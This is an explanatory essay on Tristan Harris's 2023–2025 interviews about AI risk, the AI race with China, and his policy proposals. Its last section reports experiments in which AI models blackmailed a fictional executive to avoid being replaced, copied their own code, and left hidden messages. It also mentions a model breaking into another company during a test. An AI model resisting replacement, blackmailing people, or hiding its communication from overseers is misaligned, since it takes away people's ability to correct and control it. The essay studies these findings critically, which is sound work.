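# Tristan Harris's media appearances and interviews on AI, 2023–2025

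## Who is Tristan Harris, and where and why did he speak about AI?

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist who became one of the most frequently interviewed critics of the AI industry between 2023 and 2025. He speaks for the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Before that, he studied computer science at Stanford University and started a small software company, Apture, which Google bought in 2011. At Google he joined the Gmail team, and in 2013 he wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages urging the company to distract its users less. He sent it to about 50 friends for comment. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he recalled that some 500 people had it open at once the next day. Google let him stay on as a "design ethicist", studying how software could respect people's attention.

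Most people know him from *The Social Dilemma*, a September 2020 Netflix documentary in which he and other former technology workers describe how social media companies compete for attention. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced Harris and Raskin at a 2023 talk, which The Singju Post also transcribed, and said the film had reached 100 million people in 190 countries. A blurb for Harris's conversation with the comedian Trevor Noah, on Anghami's *Tristan Harris* page, still describes him as "the guy from 'The Social Dilemma' documentary".

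### The calls of January 2023

Harris dates his turn to AI to January 2023. He gave his fullest account of it in March 2026 on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. He said that people inside AI laboratories called him and Raskin to tell them that a huge jump in capabilities was coming. They meant GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The callers described the race between the companies as dangerous and out of control, and they wanted Harris and Raskin to alert the public and the institutions in Washington. Harris answered that plenty of people had worked on AI safety for years, and asked why they weren't dealing with the problem. "I wasn't really tracking AI," he told Hagens. He compared the experience to getting a call from the Robert Oppenheimers of the Manhattan Project.

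The two men then interviewed about a hundred people in the field and used what they heard in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco to contacts in government, national security and the media. Many of the arguments in Harris's later interviews come from that talk. After the talk, the Center focused entirely on AI.

Harris gave Hagens no names, so the story rests on his word, but he has told it consistently. In August 2023 he told Hugh Hewitt (2023), a centre-right radio host and lawyer, that people inside OpenAI and Google had asked for help in raising awareness, and he used the Manhattan Project comparison then too. He also told Hewitt that he had once thought fears about AI were science fiction. In November 2025 he said that he had not thought AI worth worrying about at all until "the last two, three years". Being a convert rather than a lifelong alarmist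 helps his credibility, but it also means that he came late to a field with a long literature and that people who were already frightened introduced him to it.

Harris now treats social media and AI, the two halves of his career, as one subject. He describes the social media feed as "a little baby AI" that only chose which posts to show people, and says even that did great damage. The feed is an example of narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. Harris does not oppose narrow AI in itself and wants much more of it in farming, manufacturing and teaching.

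Harris objects to the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all or nearly all the mental work that people do. He blames race dynamics, in which each company or country moves faster than it thinks safe because it fears a rival will get there first. He says the companies are racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress accelerates. He fears loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A more immediate worry is AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants.

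### The appearances

Most of the earlier dates and lengths below come from the Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* page, which lists dozens of interviews and articles for 2023 and 2024. The running times for Bill Maher's show come from TheTVDB's *Episode 636* (2023) and *Episode 701* (2025).

| Date | Programme | Length | Subject or format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | NBC Nightly News, with Lester Holt | 4 min | News film with Raskin on the "race to recklessness" |
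| 2 June 2023 (repost) | On with Kara Swisher | Podcast episode | AI risk in general |
| 17 August 2023 | Hugh Hewitt | About 1 h | *The AI Dilemma*, trust, regulation |
| 13 October 2023 | Real Time with Bill Maher | Part of 59 min | One-to-one interview |
| 19 December 2023 | The Joe Rogan Experience | 2.5 h | Conversation with Raskin |
| 19 December 2023 | What Now? with Trevor Noah | 66 min | Saving people "from AI" |
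| 22 and 29 February 2024 | How I Built This | 28 and 32 min | Risks of fast deployment, and remedies |
| 12 September 2024 | Oprah Winfrey's AI special, ABC | Part of 63 min | Emerging risks, with Raskin |
| 1 August 2025 | Real Time with Bill Maher | Part of 58 min | "AI uncontrollability", the race with China |
| 6 October 2025 | The Daily Show, with Jon Stewart | Part of an episode | Entry-level jobs, speed before safety |
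| 27 November 2025 | The Diary of a CEO, with Steven Bartlett | Over 2 h | AGI, jobs, AI companions, public action |
| December 2025 | Prof G | Podcast episode | Conversation with Scott Galloway |
| 26 December 2025 | GZERO World, with Ian Bremmer | Part of 27 min | Incentives, children, China |

The NBC film's short format left little room for detail. Holt asked whether the companies could police themselves, a question that much of AI policy depends on. Harris answered "No" several times, and the film moved on. Holt did briefly report replies from Microsoft and Google. Nobody from a company answered Harris on *The Diary of a CEO*, where Bartlett said he had been inviting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for two years without success.

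Harris gets only a few minutes on television specials and talk shows, which he shares with other guests and segments. ABC gave Winfrey's programme, *AI and the Future of Us*, an hour of prime time. According to ABC's *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'*, Harris and Raskin shared it with the director of the FBI, a novelist and a YouTube presenter who demonstrated the technology. Maher's show is also divided into parts, which Icon Vs. Icon describes as a monologue, one-to-one interviews, a panel and a closing segment. InsideHook's *Bill Maher Returned From Summer Break With AI On His Mind* reports that Harris made two points in the August 2025 episode. He said that AI models try to preserve themselves under threat, which he attributed to "the nature of AI itself" rather than to any one company, and that what matters in the contest with China is who governs the technology better. TVmaze's *Tristan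 Harris* lists similarly few topics for *The Daily Show*.

On Bartlett's long podcast, Harris had time to explain step by step why automating research would matter more than a better chatbot, to describe at length an imagined world that had fixed social media, and to stop in the middle of a point about jobs because it "wasn't quite right". Bartlett questioned him little and mostly agreed, backing up Harris's reports of what AI executives say in private with second-hand stories of his own.

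Bremmer's interview was much shorter but more informative. On GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), he told Harris that a pause in AI development seemed "an utterly impossible position to take". Harris replied that people let the difficulty of a pause stop them from even arguing for one. Bremmer then asked whether Harris wanted restraint only in releasing AI into society, not in industrial uses. Harris agreed, and added that the country needed narrow applications for industry and for military parity. This position is much more limited than the international agreement to pause or slow down that he urged on Bartlett's programme.

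Bartlett's episode is titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!" When Bartlett asked whether AGI would arrive, Harris said that it would, that it was "not clear how long it will take", and that most people in the industry expected it in two to ten years. The title gives only the low end of that range and omits that it was an estimate from people in the industry, though Bartlett repeated the full range later in the conversation. It would be unfair to hold Harris to a deadline of November 2027 based on the title. The call to protest is better supported, since Harris did say that change would take "a massive public movement".

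### Why he gives interviews

Harris told Bartlett that "mass public awareness" was one of the biggest bottlenecks to change, and that the interview was among the most effective things he could do about it. His reasoning is roughly that AI companies get away with following their incentives because most people do not know where those incentives lead, and that anyone who sees the outcome clearly will not want it. He says that almost everyone he walks through the argument asks afterwards how to help. He concludes that clarity gives people the courage to act, an idea he credits to the media critic Neil Postman. In his view, each person also needs to know that others have seen the same thing, because a lone objector feels powerless.

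Harris therefore asked viewers to send the video to the ten most powerful people they know, and to ask each of them to do the same. To encourage this, Bartlett offered every viewer a personal link that would count how many people they had brought to the episode, and promised merchandise to those who spread it fastest.

The same theory guides the choice of programmes. The Center for Humane Technology's *Statement on Media Appearances* explains that the organisation deliberately seeks audiences who have not heard its message or may doubt it, and that an appearance does not endorse the host. Harris has accordingly talked to Glenn Beck and Fox News as well as to MSNBC and Jon Stewart. The organisation also complains that ordinary coverage of AI hides what is at stake. However, its policy favours hosts who have large audiences and are open to a "respectful, learning-based discussion", so it will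 find sceptical listeners more reliably than sceptical interviewers.

Harris's favourite precedent for the idea that clarity produces action is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. He told Bartlett that its broadcast in the Soviet Union helped set the conditions for arms control between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Hewitt, who served in the Reagan administration, had told Harris two years earlier that the film had no effect on the Soviet Union because the Russians who saw it had no power. He added that its inclusion in *The AI Dilemma* had made him less confident in the talk. Harris replied that the Soviet collapse had many causes and returned to the subject of AI. Hewitt relied on his own experience rather than documents, and his objection does not address the film's effect on American opinion. Still, Harris kept using the example without mentioning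 the dispute.

Harris's own film, *The Social Dilemma*, is a better test of what public awareness can achieve, and the result is mixed. Harris conceded to Bartlett that he and his colleagues "weren't ready" to turn the attention it drew into concrete demands, and many of the reforms he wanted have not happened. He said others have begun, including lawsuits against Meta by about 40 state attorneys general, phone-free schools, and Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. Bartlett raised the example of climate change, where decades of public warnings had met resistance from economic interests. Harris accepted the comparison and said AI would be even harder to address, because it brings military and scientific advantages as well as growth. His account suggests that awareness is necessary but far from sufficient.

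### The "doomer" charge and a sceptical host

Since Harris took up the subject of AI, some people have suspected him of being a "doomer", a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. In March 2023, *Wired* ran an article headlined "How to Start an AI Panic", which the Center for Humane Technology lists on its own press page. The Center's *Feed Drop* (2023) advertises that the technology journalist Kara Swisher pressed him on whether he was a doomsday prepper.

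Harris raised the charge himself with Bartlett. He called his position "the deepest form of optimism", since he looks at a bad outcome and still insists on choosing another. A doomer, he said, would be someone who thought the outcome inevitable and gave up. (The remark in the same interview that people in big tech "think I'm a doomer" is Bartlett speaking about himself; The Singju Post often swaps the two men's names.)

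This refutes the accusation of fatalism, but it is a weaker answer to the more common complaint that he exaggerates the danger. Harris is pessimistic about what happens if nobody intervenes, and he challenges anyone who calls themselves an optimist to say "on what grounds". Whether his pessimism is justified depends on the evidence for each risk, not on how "doomer" is defined.

Hewitt came closest to checking Harris's work. He first quizzed Harris on Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built America's nuclear navy, and Alger Hiss, the American official accused of spying for the Soviet Union, but Harris knew neither name. Hewitt then said he had looked for the Manhattan Project scientists who, according to *The AI Dilemma*, had killed themselves, and had found none. Harris retreated to a vaguer claim about people worried by nuclear weapons. Hewitt asked for an annotated version of the talk so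 that others could verify it, and asked who funded the Center. Harris named the Ford and Hewlett foundations, Omidyar, some donors who had made money in cryptocurrency, and one past grant from George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

Hewitt still ended the hour "very persuaded" and judged that Harris was sounding the alarm responsibly. But the errors Hewitt had caught were in the history, which he knew well. He had said at the start that there was a gap between them on the technology, and he largely took Harris's word on that subject.

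## Why does he say the AI race is dangerous, and what would he do about it?

Harris's case against the AI race is mostly about incentives. He reminded Bartlett of the investor Charlie Munger's saying that anyone who knows the incentive can predict the outcome. He argues that social media companies earned money from attention, so they built products that captured it, and that AI companies want to win the race, so they will neglect whatever slows them down. Harris has made this argument since 2023, but his account of what the companies are racing towards has changed considerably.

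### From releasing chatbots to building AGI

In March 2023 Harris described a race for the market, telling Lester Holt on NBC that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier was "like firing the starting gun". Other companies concluded that they would lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, if they did not release AI products too. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," he said, because nobody could release the technology that quickly and also get it right. This is a familiar argument about competition and product safety, and it does not depend on AI becoming smarter than people. A government could respond with existing tools such as compulsory testing.

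By November 2025, Harris was describing the race as one to build AGI. He told Bartlett that a discovery in rocketry doesn't advance medicine, but an advance in general intelligence would speed up every field, because people do all science by thinking. He said the winner would also get better at military planning, business strategy, share trading and hacking, and called AI a "power pump" for economic, scientific and military advantage.

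Recursive self-improvement raises the stakes further. Harris asked listeners to imagine that OpenAI could replace its few thousand employees with an AI researcher and then copy it 100 million times. The copies would design better AI, which would do better research. Unlike nuclear weapons, he said, AI can help invent better versions of itself by improving the chips, code and data that go into it. On this view, a small lead could soon become impossible to close. Someone who believes that will regard lost jobs, higher energy prices and security risks as minor compared with living under a rival's AGI forever.

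On GZERO World in December 2025, Bremmer doubted that a goal as distant as AGI could drive companies that had to satisfy investors at the next round of fundraising. Harris replied by describing a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and attracts users. The model and its users attract investment, which pays for chips and engineers, and the users also supply training data. The company then uses the chips, engineers and data to build the next model. In this later argument, the race to deploy that he had described in 2023 is how companies pay for the race to AGI.

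The newer version explains more, including why companies spend so much on larger models when they could concentrate on selling useful tools to factories. But it also requires a further assumption, because the race is winner-take-all only if the leader pulls away before the others catch up. Harris gave no evidence that this will happen. He said that the people spending trillions of dollars believe it, "whether you believe it or not". Their belief alone would explain their haste, so his argument depends heavily on whether they actually hold it.

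### What AI leaders say in private

Harris's most alarming evidence on this point is second-hand. He told Bartlett he had heard about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, whom he did not name, who had considered a gamble with a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. The man reportedly said he would "clearly accelerate". Bartlett said a friend had told him almost the same thing about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Harris and Bartlett may have heard the same anecdote, so Bartlett's account does not necessarily confirm Harris's.

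Harris also read out a friend's summary of conversations with people at the top of the industry. According to the friend, when he pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on determinism, then on the inevitable replacement of biological life by digital life, and then on the belief that this would be a good thing anyway. They found it "thrilling to start an exciting fire" and felt that they would die either way. In the summary, which The Singju Post prints in full, the friend merges many people into a single voice, without naming them or specifying how many held each view. The summary therefore cannot establish what AI leaders in general think, though it may describe a few people accurately.

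Harris used these stories to contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Everyone loses a nuclear war, so every government has a reason to prevent one. Harris suggested that the head of an AI company sees the outcomes differently. If he keeps control of a well-behaved AI, he becomes "God and emperor of the world". If he loses control of a benevolent AI, it still runs the world tolerably. Even if the AI kills everyone, he will have built humanity's successor. This is speculation about other people's psychology, and Harris also told Bartlett that he thought all of these people cared about humanity on some level.

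Public events are better evidence for the race. Elon Musk warned for years that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, then entered the race himself after ChatGPT appeared. Harris pointed out that Musk and Altman had started OpenAI because they did not trust Google to build AI safely, and that Dario Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he did not trust OpenAI either. Each new company was meant to make AI safer but also added a competitor. People with good intentions can produce a reckless race if each trusts himself more than the others.

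### "China will build it anyway"

Bartlett raised the usual objection to slowing down, that if America stops to think about safety, China will reach AGI first and America will be its "lapdog". Harris answered that people who say this make a "swap" without noticing. They accept that the AI now being built is uncontrollable, then imagine China building a controllable one. He bases the claim that it is uncontrollable on tests in which models blackmailed and deceived people. He said China would be building the same uncontrollable AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party wants such a system no more than Washington does, because it cares about survival and control above everything else. In his view, the two governments therefore have reason to negotiate a pause, a slowdown or a set of red lines.

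Harris's reply is that winning the race is worth less if the winner may be unable to control the AGI it builds. A government that gets there first gains dominance if it can control the AGI and faces disaster if it cannot. If it thinks control is very unlikely, it has almost nothing to win by racing and gives up little by signing a treaty. If it thinks control is likely, racing may look sensible, especially when the alternative is letting a rival try alone. Harris's reply therefore succeeds only if both governments think control is unlikely and each believes that the other thinks so too. His own anecdote shows how hard this condition is to meet, since the co-founder reportedly would speed up even if the risk of extinction were 20%. Harris stated the condition in October 2026 on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), where he said the race changes once people fear a loss for everyone more than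 they fear losing to a rival.

A government could agree that today's models are unreliable and still expect its own engineers to fix them. It might also gain a great deal from systems short of AGI. Harris himself says that China concentrates on practical uses such as public services, robotics and cheap electric cars, citing a *New York Times* article by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu. Bremmer took the same view and wondered why there was a race with China over something China was not deploying. But if they are right, Beijing would lose little by giving up AGI and could go on competing in everything else, including weapons. AGI development is also hard to separate from work on practical systems. Harris says that companies want AI that is good at programming because it will automate AI research, but the same skill is useful in factories and banks.

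In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which treats winning the race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Little more than a week later, Harris told Maher that what counted was "who's better at governing the technology", InsideHook reported. His standard example is social media, where he says America beat China and got a more anxious, polarised and distracted population.

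The example shows that a country can harm itself with a technology in which it leads, but not that it can safely fall behind. A government that regulates chatbots well could still face an enemy with better weapons. When Bartlett objected that a country has to build AGI before it can govern it, Harris replied, "Well, or you don't," and recommended a race to build narrow AI for schools, farms and factories. He also accepts that America must match China's military uses of AI, so he disagrees with the Action Plan less about whether to compete than about which areas to compete in.

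### The historical precedents

Harris cites historical examples to argue that rivals can restrain themselves. The examples are real, but he is careless with the details, which often weaken his point.

On NBC, Harris compared the agreement he wanted to the nuclear test ban treaty, in which he said "all the nations" had agreed not to "deploy nukes above ground". The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not limit deployment. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, but France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air for years. The signatories moved their tests underground and continued to develop new weapons. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for stopping an arms race, though a good one for enemies accepting a limit that each can check from a distance.

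The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was much more successful. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Harris said that this had "basically completely reversed" the problem, then corrected himself and put full recovery at around 2050. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. The larger problem with the comparison to AI is that CFCs were a small part of the economy and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

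Bartlett objected that decades of warnings about climate change had not overcome economic interests. Harris replied that the closer a technology is to the centre of a country's economy, the harder it is to reach an international agreement about it. Fossil fuels are near the centre, and he considers AI harder still, "the hardest coordination challenge that we will ever face". By his own rule, the Montreal Protocol was an easy case, so its success is little evidence that countries could agree on AI.

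Harris's account of *The Day After*, the television film whose influence Hewitt disputed, also conflicts with the dates. He put the Soviet broadcast in "1987 or 1989", before what he described as the first arms control talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. Soviet television showed it in 1987, after the two leaders had held summits in Geneva and Reykjavik. There is better evidence that the film affected Reagan, who saw it before its American broadcast in 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". That supports the idea that a film can move a powerful viewer, which is closer to Harris's request that people send his interview to the ten most powerful people they know than to his hopes for mass awareness.

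Harris has given two accounts of how the US and China reached their understanding on nuclear command. He told Bartlett that in 2023 the Chinese leadership asked the Biden administration to put AI risk on the agenda, and that the two sides eventually agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A month later he told Bremmer that Xi Jinping had added the nuclear question at the last minute before his final summit with Joe Biden. At that summit, in Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than Harris's description because it does not exclude AI from early warning or other parts of the command system, and it came with no means of verification. It is still his most relevant precedent because it involves both the US and China and concerns AI. But it is a limited one, because the commitment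 "seems fairly obvious," as Bremmer said, and neither government gave up anything it wanted.

Harris cited the Indus Waters Treaty as proof that enemies can cooperate on "existential safety". He said that India and Pakistan had cooperated over their shared rivers for 60 years, even while they were shooting at each other. The treaty, signed in 1960, did survive several wars. But Harris left out that India had suspended its participation after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir in April 2025, seven months before he spoke.

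Harris only briefly mentioned the 1995 agreement to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, but it suits his argument better. Governments agreed to the ban before such weapons were widely used, and Harris likewise wants them to act on AI before the harm occurs. However, the lasers had modest military value, whereas he describes AGI as a source of "infinite power".

### What he asks for

Harris's demands have grown as the prize for winning the race has grown. In 2023 Holt asked whether it was realistic to tell the head of one company to take a pause. "It's not realistic to ask one company," Harris replied, and he said he wanted the companies to come together in a "constructive positive dialogue". This was in tension with his insistence in the same film that the industry could not police itself, and his comparison with the test ban already suggested a role for governments.

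By 2025 Harris's plan centred on governments. He wanted the leading powers to negotiate an agreement and enforce it by monitoring compute, the advanced chips and data centres that AI companies use to train their models. He compared compute to the uranium in nuclear weapons, since both are physical ingredients that inspectors can track. He suggested that countries could check each other's data centres without revealing their secrets by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. He admitted that such a system would be hard to build. He also wanted AI companies to disclose more about their work before AI begins recursively improving itself, so that governments would know what they were negotiating about.

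His other proposals do not depend on China. He told Bartlett and Bremmer that he wanted:

- compulsory safety testing and common standards for all AI companies
- liability laws, so that companies pay for the harm their products do
- protection for whistleblowers, who now risk losing valuable stock options if they speak out
- restrictions on AI companions for children
- narrow AI, such as tutors that help with homework without acting as a friend.

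These measures suit the race he described in 2023 better than the one he described in 2025. The threat of a lawsuit may well stop a company from rushing out a dangerous chatbot, but it is unlikely to deter anyone who expects to own the world economy. Harris's plan depends on the treaty and compute monitoring to restrain people with that ambition.

Monitoring risks giving governments too much control over AI, a danger Harris recognises in general terms. He says the world is heading for one of two bad outcomes. If everyone gets powerful AI, some people will use it to cause catastrophes that the law cannot prevent. If a few companies or governments control it, they can build systems of mass surveillance and robot armies that citizens cannot resist. He wants a "narrow path" between the two that preserves checks and balances, and he argues that every new power requires a new right, such as a right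 to "cognitive liberty" once AI can manipulate people's thinking. But a government that decides who may use large amounts of compute has moved towards central control, and Harris did not explain who would supervise it. Bartlett said he could not imagine governments choosing not to use AI for surveillance, and Harris answered only that the public must put pressure on them before it happens.

That pressure is supposed to come from voters and protesters. Harris told viewers to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a "tier one issue". The call to protest, which gave the episode its title, came first from Bartlett. The earliest mention of protest is a remark that people may not march in the streets until they feel enough pain. The transcript labels the speaker as Harris, but the remark continues a thought of Bartlett's. Near the end, Bartlett asked what people should do and said, "I think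 we need to protest." Harris answered, "Yeah, I think it's going to come to that," and went on to call for a mass movement, but he did not say whom people should protest against or what would count as success.

### Talks with China and a delay at Anthropic

Events in 2026 tested parts of this programme. In February the American delegation to an AI summit in India was still promoting "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September, however, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described as producing no major breakthroughs. They met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China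 Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although the US had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just beforehand.

Harris was right that the two governments could talk about AI while competing over it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, which also fits Harris's view of what Beijing wants. Trump's position is harder to reconcile with Harris's view. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He evidently still thought there was something to win. A channel for reporting accidents makes a race less dangerous but does not slow it.

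More people in the industry came to share Harris's view that companies would have to act together. In July, OpenAI paused training after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said afterwards, "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for an international effort to make a deliberate slowdown possible.

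Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a step Harris had called unrealistic to ask of a single company. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as noting that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

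The delay probably achieved little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the large training run is on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the estimate is probably slightly too low. It comes from a model of a very uncertain process, and the group favours a much longer pause, but even a delay several times as long would be short. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

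Harris was therefore too pessimistic about whether one company would slow down voluntarily, but his reason for wanting the companies to move together looks sound. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same case to Fortune (2026) in September, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei has not adopted Harris's answer about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, he supports talks with Beijing on AI safety but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, who is closer to Harris, argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

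## What does he say about losing control of AI, and does the evidence bear him out?

Harris's reply about China depends on AI being "uncontrollable", but his reasons for calling it that changed between 2023 and 2025. At first he pointed to what experts feared and did not know. Later he cited experiments in which AI models had misbehaved.

### Expert ignorance and expert fear

In the NBC film of March 2023, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Harris told Holt that "we literally don't know how it works" and that nobody knew everything it would do. Both statements are fair. Engineers train a language model on huge amounts of text, adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can work out from those numbers everything the model will do in a new situation. The second statement is the more worrying, because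 not knowing how something works is not always dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it worked, because they knew from experience what it did.

Holt asked why a person couldn't just pull the plug. Harris answered that the technology was spreading into too many hands, and that it would be hard enough to pull the plug on Google or Microsoft alone. He was describing a political and economic problem that would exist even if every AI system did exactly as its user asked.

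In the film, Holt reported that in a recent survey nearly half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. When Holt asked Raskin for his own view, Raskin said he didn't know. He asked Holt to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone, and Holt said he would stay at the gate.

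AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had run the survey in 2022. It contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. One question concerned the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, so NBC reported the figure correctly. But the median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents said zero.

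*The AI Dilemma* contained a harsher version, in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct from their inability to control AI. That figure came from a different question, which only about 160 people answered. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Harris and Raskin left out.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a larger survey published by Katja Grace and colleagues in January 2024, received answers from 2,778 researchers, a response rate of about 15%. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. That share rose as high as 51% on other questions about extinction or disempowerment. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Raskin's "50%" is therefore at the high end, though even a third of specialists giving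 such an answer would be alarming in any other industry.

The aeroplane comparison is misleading mainly because it treats these answers as engineering estimates. Aircraft engineers have a finished design, test flights and decades of crash records. The researchers were guessing about a machine that nobody had built, and most of them did not specialise in its safety. Their guesses also changed a lot with the wording. In the larger survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to automate every occupation until 2116. Such unstable answers can show that many experts have not ruled out a disaster, but they can't establish how likely one is.

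### The blackmail experiment

By 2025 Harris had better evidence to cite. He raised AI models' attempts at self-preservation with Maher in August and discussed them in detail in November, in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). He told Bartlett there was evidence "that we didn't have even six months ago".

His main example was *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers, one at a time, in charge of email at a fictional company. From the messages, each model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It could accept being replaced, or threaten to expose him. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave the results for the five companies that Harris mentioned:

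| Company | Model | Blackmail rate | Harris's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | None |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta | 80% | "Might have" been 96% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 79% |

Harris told Bartlett that "all of the leading AI models" blackmailed between 79% and 96% of the time. He had the range right for these five models and was wrong only about xAI, about which he signalled he was unsure. But the range does not cover all 16 models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed in 12% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 in 9% of runs of an adapted version of the test.

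He also said the AI would "independently come up with the strategy" of blackmail. Nobody told the models to do it, but the researchers had planted the affair in the emails and removed the alternatives. Nolan quotes them as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other ways out. In 2025 they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

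Harris did not always mention these conditions. The description of an August 2025 episode of his Center for Humane Technology podcast, *“Rogue AI” Used to be a Science Fiction Trope. Not Anymore*, limits the claim to "certain scenarios", and he told Bartlett that the company was fictional. But on GZERO World in December he said only that models facing replacement "will threaten to blackmail a company leader". A viewer could easily have concluded that a chatbot had threatened a real executive.

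Harris added that models copy their own code to preserve themselves and leave themselves messages that people cannot read. Researchers have reported versions of both behaviours in tests designed to look for them.

His claim about software is more solid. He told Bartlett that over the summer AI had found 15 vulnerabilities in open-source programs on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. The number matches *CyberGym*, a 2025 University of California, Berkeley, study in which AI agents found 15 previously unknown flaws in current software. The researchers had built a test around known flaws, of which the best agent reproduced only about 12%, and the new flaws turned up partly as a by-product. Harris made it sound as though someone had simply pointed the AI at GitHub, but he was right to take the result seriously. Unlike the blackmail study, though, it concerns what AI can do rather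 than what it tends to do. A model that finds flaws on request is a powerful tool for attackers and defenders, but it isn't out of control.

### Are the tests contrived?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between capability and propensity in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They criticise research into "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The project collapsed when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

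They cite the blackmail study as an example of an elaborate fiction that steers a model towards bad behaviour. They argue that it shows models can produce blackmail, but reveals little about how often models would do so in a less contrived setting. They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the menacing story. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Likewise, a good actor can play a gangster without being inclined to violence.

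This criticism applies to Harris more than to Anthropic's researchers, who published their caveats. Summerfield and colleagues warn that later readers tend to treat preliminary results as firmer than they are, and the change in Harris's wording between August and December fits that pattern. But they also say they want better methods because the risks deserve serious attention.

The blackmail study is also less open to criticism than some of the others they discuss. In its control condition, which removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone. Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A model's statements don't reliably show what drives its behaviour, but this difference is hard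 to reconcile with the idea that it was merely acting out an obvious story.

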